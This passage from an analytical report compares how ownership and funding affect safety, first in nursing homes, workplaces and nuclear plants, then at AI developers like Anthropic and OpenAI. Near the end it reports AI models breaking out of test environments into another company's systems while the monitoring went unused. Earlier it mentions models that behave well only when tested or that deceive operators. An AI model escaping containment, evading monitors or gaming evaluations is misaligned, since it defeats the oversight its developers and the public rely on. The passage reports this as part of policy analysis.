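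The estimate implies about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years if it applies to every Medicare patient in the study who went to one of these homes. That total is less certain than the 11%, because the method mainly measures the effect on people who choose a home for its location. The economists used further modelling to argue that the average patient faced a similar increase, although some patients did slightly better. They could not fully rule out that the funds chose homes that differed in unmeasured ways, though these homes showed no sign of getting worse before the buyouts.

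After a buyout, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. Homes hired more registered nurses, which may explain why the sickest patients suffered less than others relative to their normal risk. Interest payments more than tripled, and quality fell most in the homes with the largest debts. For example, the Carlyle Group bought the chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion in 2007 and sold its buildings for $6.1 billion in 2011. The chain then had to pay rent on nursing homes it had previously owned, and it entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

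### Fewer injuries after other buyouts

Private equity had the opposite effect in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020), which compared workplaces of listed US companies that private equity bought between 1997 and 2007 with workplaces of similar size in the same industries. Annual injuries fell by between 11.1% and 15.0%, beginning in the second year after the buyout. At the average workplace, with 448 employees, that meant three or four fewer injuries a year.

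Government inspectors who arrived without warning also became 22% to 29% less likely to find a serious violation, which suggests that reported injuries did not fall only because new owners discouraged workers from reporting them. The funds did not choose companies at random, so some of these workplaces might have become safer anyway, though their injury rates had not been falling faster than those of similar workplaces beforehand.

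Executives told the researchers that the new owners had monitored operations more closely, including safety in some cases. Injuries fell less in companies that took on more debt, which fits Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier finding. On average, better management seems to have outweighed the effect of debt. Injuries showed no clear change when private equity firms bought companies that were not on the stock market.

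Part of the benefit may therefore have come from leaving the stock market. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts followed or whose large shareholders traded often, both possible signs of pressure for quick results. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that safety got worse when US coal mines passed from private owners to listed companies, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. The decline in safety was concentrated where shareholders probably found it hardest to see what managers were doing, and where the previous owner had strong local ties. This fits Bernstein's suggestion that managers of newly listed companies favour what the market can easily understand.

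### Why the results differ

Four conditions could explain why profit and safety go together in some businesses and conflict in others. The table compares these conditions in five cases. Its entries are rough judgments, because no study measured all four.

| Case | Does an accident stop revenue? | Can customers judge safety? | Does a regulator inspect? | Is money short? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
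| Airlines with falling profits | Partly | They notice crashes, but not poor maintenance | Yes | Often | More accidents |
| Nuclear plants sold to market owners | Yes, if the plant closes | No | Yes, and it can close the plant | Usually not | No worse, perhaps safer |
| Nursing homes bought by private equity | Rarely | Poorly | Yes, but demand barely responds to bad ratings | More debt and rent | More deaths |
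| Listed companies bought by private equity | Partly, through lost work and fines | Customers cannot, but workers partly can | Sometimes, without warning | More debt | Fewer injuries |
| Metal mines when prices rise | Partly | No | Yes | No | More injuries |

The revenue lost when safety fails best explains the contrast between reactors and nursing homes. The average nursing home gets about 75% of its income from the government, which pays a fixed amount per day whatever the quality of care. The home may therefore lose very little money if a patient develops an infection because nobody had time to wash them. But the risk of losing revenue is not enough by itself to make mines safe, since a high metal price also makes working quickly more profitable.

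Owners can have a financial reason to be careful even when customers cannot tell whether a product is safe. A household does not know whether its electricity came from a well-run reactor, but the reactor's owner loses money when it closes. Publishing quality ratings may not help much. Earlier research found that families hardly responded to nursing homes' scores, and Gupta and colleagues found that care got worse mainly in the homes that depended most on Medicare. Competition may still help, since another study they cite found that private equity owners increased nursing staff in competitive markets and reduced it where a few homes dominated.

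Inspection is not enough either, because nursing homes have inspectors too. Nuclear regulation was probably effective because regulators could stop a business from earning money. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) also finds that reactors with longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. The delays may have led to better plants, though owners who faced long reviews may have differed in other ways. *Nuclear power's new rule book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes court rulings, laws and executive orders that are quickly changing American licensing rules to speed up new reactors, so Hausman's results may not hold under the new system.

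A shortage of cash made safety worse in most of these studies, but it was not always decisive. Companies became safer after private equity bought them, even though they had more debt. With only five cases and four overlapping conditions, it is impossible to tell exactly how much each condition contributes. The clearest finding is that the same kind of owner can reduce deaths in one business and increase them in another.

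### Whether the conditions hold for AI

An AI accident doesn't always cost the developer revenue. If a model deletes a customer's files, the customer can leave. But if a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital, the model still works for paying customers, and the developer can often add a safeguard without taking it off the market. When the developer can keep selling the model, its financial position is closer to a nursing home's than to a reactor owner's.

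A regulator could change this by making a developer withdraw its models after a serious incident. Anthropic would lose about $5.7 billion if it had to withdraw all its models for a month, based on its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A precaution that cut the chance of such a shutdown by 10 percentage points would protect $570 million in expected revenue. The penalty would have less effect on a start-up that expected to run out of money within weeks, for the same reason that the owner of a reactor close to retirement might skip a repair.

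Business customers can test an AI model on their own work, so they can judge it better than most families can judge a nursing home. But they have much less reason to test for dangers to outsiders, and they may be unable to tell whether the model behaves well only when it detects a test. Public ratings of developers' safety practices could help, but the experience of nursing homes suggests buyers may ignore them.

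AI also has few inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations inspectors permanently at every operating plant, while much of the testing of frontier models depends on access that developers choose to give. The UK's AI Security Institute can find a dangerous capability in a model, but it has no general power to shut down the developer. AI inspectors would have a harder job, because they know much less about what makes a model safe than nuclear engineers know about cooling a reactor.

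The right comparison depends on how much cash a developer has. A start-up with four months of runway resembles a small airline after a bad year. Anthropic has plenty of cash, so for now it looks more like a mine when metal prices are high. Customers want more of its product, and every engineer or chip used for tests could instead help it sell more, so its delay cost in the earlier safety-spending model is high. If growth slowed, its fixed computing bills could act like debt, and within a few years it might have faced pressure from both high demand and a shortage of cash.

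### Small accidents and catastrophes

Researchers could measure safety in these studies because accidents happened often enough to count. The average workplace in the buyout study had about 30 injuries a year before the buyout. Even in aviation, the airlines Rose studied each averaged more than one accident a year. Researchers could count many ordinary AI failures, such as leaked data or dangerous instructions, in the same way if developers reported them consistently.

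Ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that AI developers were careful. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing one. The chance that none happens in ten years is then 61% (0.99^50). If each developer's annual risk were 3%, the chance would still be 22%. It would be even harder to tell whether developers with one kind of funder were more careful than those with another.

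Researchers usually have to assume that a company with fewer small accidents also has a lower risk of disaster. This is often reasonable, because good maintenance can prevent both, but it can be badly wrong. At the Texas City refinery, investigators found that a low rate of personal injuries had given a misleading picture of the danger of an explosion. An AI developer could similarly reduce bad advice and abusive language, which customers see every day, while doing little about a model that might deceive its operators. Its funders could easily mistake the drop in ordinary failures for protection against a catastrophe.

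## What AI developers with different funders have done about safety

AI developers mostly choose what to tell the public about safety, so anyone comparing developers with different funders has to rely on indirect signs, all of which can mislead. These include how much computing power developers use for safety, which tests they publish, whether they delay releases or keep their promises, and how outsiders rate them.

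### What outsiders can measure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed ways for the public to track frontier developers. The company has published the clearest figure for how much a developer devotes to safety. Safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That week may have been unusual, and Anthropic decided for itself what counted as safety work.

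The figure also leaves out the computing used to serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that at least 73% of one frontier developer's computing costs, according to its accounts, were for something other than serving paying customers. If Anthropic used 73% of its computing for research, safety research would use about 4.4% of the total. For comparison, Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and others for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

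A small share of a large computing budget can still be a lot of money. If half of the $5.9 billion a month that Anthropic has committed to computing goes to research, and safety's share of research computing stays at 6%, Anthropic will spend about $177 million a month on computing for safety research. LawZero, by comparison, started with less than $30 million in total.

Some safety spending also goes towards running models for customers. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the filters that stop Claude from helping people make biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek are not known to have disclosed what share of their computing goes to safety.

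A developer that wants more computing for safety can take it from customers, which reduces revenue now, or from research on more capable models, which reduces revenue later. A funder with a short horizon would presumably prefer to take it from research. In Gan's model, the better choice for society depends on how much of the research computing could serve customers once the frontier stops advancing. In one scenario, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service over a year and a half, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Those percentages are assumptions about how risk works, not forecasts, but they suggest that giving up a fairly modest amount of revenue could reduce the risk substantially.

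Figures for safety staff are even scarcer. The Future of Life Institute, a charity, asked nine companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. In the answers it published, only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but didn't give their sizes. A headcount can also mislead, because a safety team may spend much of its time improving the product.

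Published test results depend on what the developer tests and when. Google DeepMind told the institute it had made minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the last safety tests and the release. OpenAI said outside testers finished testing its model only after employees had used it widely inside the company. These admissions make the two companies look worse than a rival that did the same but didn't answer the survey.

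Delays and promises are hard to interpret for similar reasons. A developer can cite safety as the reason for a delay it needed anyway, or hold back a model that the public didn't know existed. A developer may also have broken no promises only because it made none.

Outsiders who work inside the companies may provide better evidence, and Anthropic plans to allow this. OpenAI started a pilot in November 2026 with four organisations, including METR and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The rules cover conflicts of interest, which is sensible because Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire.

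### The AI Safety Index

The best-known rating of whole companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts read evidence gathered up to June 3 and graded the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

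No company scored above C+. The best grade for plans to control AI at least as capable as people was D+.

The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify what companies report and that it is hard to tell poor safety from poor disclosure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. Companies also earn credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but they measure agreement with the institute as much as safety.

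Two other problems matter more for a comparison of funders. One indicator measures whether a company's legal structure puts safety before profit, so the scores partly rest on the assumption that such structures work. The other problem is that Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, co-founded the institute, which ranks Anthropic first. The outside panel limits this problem, and its members criticised Anthropic severely.

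### Seven developers compared

| Developer | Main funders | Control | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Venture and state funds, Amazon, Google, and now public shareholders | Its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, SoftBank and other investors | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company, Alphabet | Alphabet, whose two founders hold most of the votes | C (2.01) |
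| Meta | Its own advertising profits | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Venture and Gulf funds, then SpaceX, which bought it in 2026 | Elon Musk | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Mainly High-Flyer, a Chinese trading firm | Liang Wenfeng, who founded both | F (0.47) |
| LawZero | Foundations and wealthy donors | Its own board | Not graded |

The grades do not follow the type of funder. Five of the nine companies in the index raised most of their money from outside investors (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and the French company Mistral), and they average 1.36. Established businesses funded the other four (Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek), which average 1.17. Scores differ far more within the first group, from 0.33 for Mistral to 2.66 for Anthropic. The venture firm Lightspeed has backed both.

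Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because the companies also differ in other ways. DeepSeek has an unusual funder, but it is also Chinese and its models are openly downloadable. The institute's reviewers thought that Chinese companies' grades largely reflected China's regulations. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that openly downloadable models did worst in a separate rating of how models behave as agents. DeepSeek would probably have scored badly in both assessments even if a foundation had funded it.

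LawZero devotes all its work to safety, but Bengio founded it for that purpose before donors gave it anything. It also has no frontier model, so it never has to decide whether to release one, which is the decision funders are most likely to disagree about.

Better data can't solve the problem of having so few developers to compare. Only three companies scored 2 or more, and the two with outside investors, Anthropic and OpenAI, rank above Google DeepMind. If the order were random, those two would still rank above Google DeepMind one time in three. The comparison can rule out a very strong rule, such as "venture money always produces careless developers", but it can't detect a moderate effect.

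Changes within one developer are better evidence, because its country and much of its staff stay the same while its funding or its conduct changes.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that month.

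The promise was smaller than it sounded. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said the company had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If the promise covered only the machines running in 2023, it came to 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of OpenAI's capacity two years later. "Secured" may also have included computers on order, so the amount is unclear.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting 20%. OpenAI is not known to have published accounts that contradict this. Daniel Kokotajlo,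 a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the staff working on long-term safety fell from about 30 to 16 that year.

Pressure from funders is a possible explanation, since ChatGPT needed the same chips and investors wanted it to grow. But no major new funder arrived and demanded the chips between the promise and the end of the team. Microsoft made its largest investment in January 2023, six months before the promise, and investors asked OpenAI to remove their profit cap in October 2024, five months after the team had gone.

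Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and lost his board seat when Altman returned, which likely left his team badly placed to win an argument about chips. Competition also increased as Google and Anthropic released stronger models. The most likely explanation is that customers' demand for computing made the promise expensive to keep and the team no longer had the influence to enforce it. Investors contributed indirectly by paying for the growth that created this demand.

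After leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. These moves increased the difference in safety expertise between OpenAI and its rivals, without any funder changing a developer's behaviour.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's precautions to what its models can do. The first version, published in September 2023, defined safety levels based on those of biology laboratories. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its precautions could handle.

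The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, replaced some fixed rules with more flexible ones. Anthropic said it had learned which requirements worked in practice, while critics thought the new thresholds were too vague to hold the company to. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stopped requiring that models of that type be secured against theft by some sophisticated insiders. The timing strongly suggests that the approaching release influenced this change. But Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 the stricter protections before it was sure the policy required them, which cost it money.

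Version 3.0, in February 2026, withdrew the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, and it would consider a delay if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.
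- Governments had not passed the rules that the first version was meant to encourage.
- A single company could not meet some of the highest security requirements alone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone, and denied that the company had given in to commercial pressure.

The index's reviewers were not persuaded, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel nevertheless gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of any company's. Panel member Stuart Russell, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's web summary, said companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentator's essay written before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, argues that neither the company's policy nor its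 customers, suppliers or public shareholders could now hold back its next training run.

Funding plausibly mattered. Anthropic had signed huge computing contracts and was heading for a stock-market listing, and a binding promise to stop would have worried investors. But it had raised $30 billion less than two weeks earlier, so it was not short of cash. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their pledges to pause. As early as April 2025, OpenAI had allowed itself to relax some requirements in response to a rival's release. Google DeepMind and Meta are funded mainly by advertising profits and did not need to please venture investors.

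When developers with such different funders make the same change, a shared cause is a more likely explanation than a funder's demand. Competition is the obvious candidate. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would pause development only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But competition is partly about money, which weakens this argument. A developer that falls behind loses customers first, and then the investors who pay for its next model.

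However, Anthropic kept some commitments that cost it money. Two days after it published the new policy, it refused to drop its two limits on military use. Those limits would have been much cheaper to keep than a promise to stop training.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI then paused training of its frontier models, which Anthropic had said it would not do alone. In July 2026, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yang's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a Chinese report on the pause, says that researchers took about a week to notice. OpenAI had monitoring tools that could have caught the models, but had not used them in this test because it underestimated what the models could do. In August, OpenAI also could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety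 policy.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives these two events as the reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement-learning training, in which models learn by trial and error, on the models it was about to release. It also left its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI moved resources towards safety.

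Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that customers will not pay for the new monitoring. The 20% overhead applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. If that work were a quarter of its research computing, the monitoring would add about 5% to the total.

OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks even though its finances gave it good reasons not to. In another Chinese report, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, Liu (2026) writes that some investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Its revenue had risen from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion in a quarter, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion, and its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic was in a much stronger position and had disclosed three break-ins by its own models during tests, but it saw no need to slow down. If funding pressure determined whether companies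 paused, OpenAI should have been more reluctant to do so than Anthropic.

New evidence about risk explains the pause better. OpenAI had just learned that its monitoring had failed, and had a model that might be far more dangerous. Regulation may have mattered too, because the government had recently intervened in one of OpenAI's releases. A second break-in could also have damaged the company's planned listing, so a careful investor might have supported the pause.

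Liu also mentions doubters who thought the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a disappointing training run. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. The two-week pause probably cost little. If new models had produced all of the $1 billion rise in quarterly revenue, postponing the next such rise by two weeks would cost about $150 million, or little more than 1% of that quarter's operating loss. OpenAI later released a model under the Astra name, and Mowshowitz lists Astra among the reasons Anthropic struggled in the third quarter. Keeping the largest training run on hold for long could cost more.

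### Releases held back and customers refused

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly for fear of starting a race among AI developers. This early decision may have been its most expensive, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won most of the consumer market. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

The funding explanation fits Anthropic's delay in releasing a chatbot quite well, because Anthropic had just completed the round that Sam Bankman-Fried led and had low expenses. FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic therefore lost its most obvious source of further money at almost the same time as its reason for waiting, because the race it feared had already started. This one case isn't enough to tell which of the two mattered more. Anthropic may also have underestimated how popular a chatbot would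 be, in which case the sacrifice looks much larger now than it did at the time.

By April 2026, Anthropic had far more revenue and far higher costs, and it again held back a model. Its Mythos model could find unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser and write working attacks, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that could use it to repair software, then released a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, in June. This suggests that a developer with commercial investors and expensive contracts can still delay a release by two months. But a general release might have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits and government action, and the company was short of computing power to serve more customers. The restricted release also brought it a great deal of publicity.

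Anthropic has also cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which Amodei says cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. The decision may have prevented some misuse, but it also suited the American government, which was then a customer.

The largest known interruptions to model releases in 2026 came from the US government. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of its release, and lifted the restriction about three weeks later. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess it. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. The two companies have different owners and investors, but neither company's funders could have prevented these interruptions.
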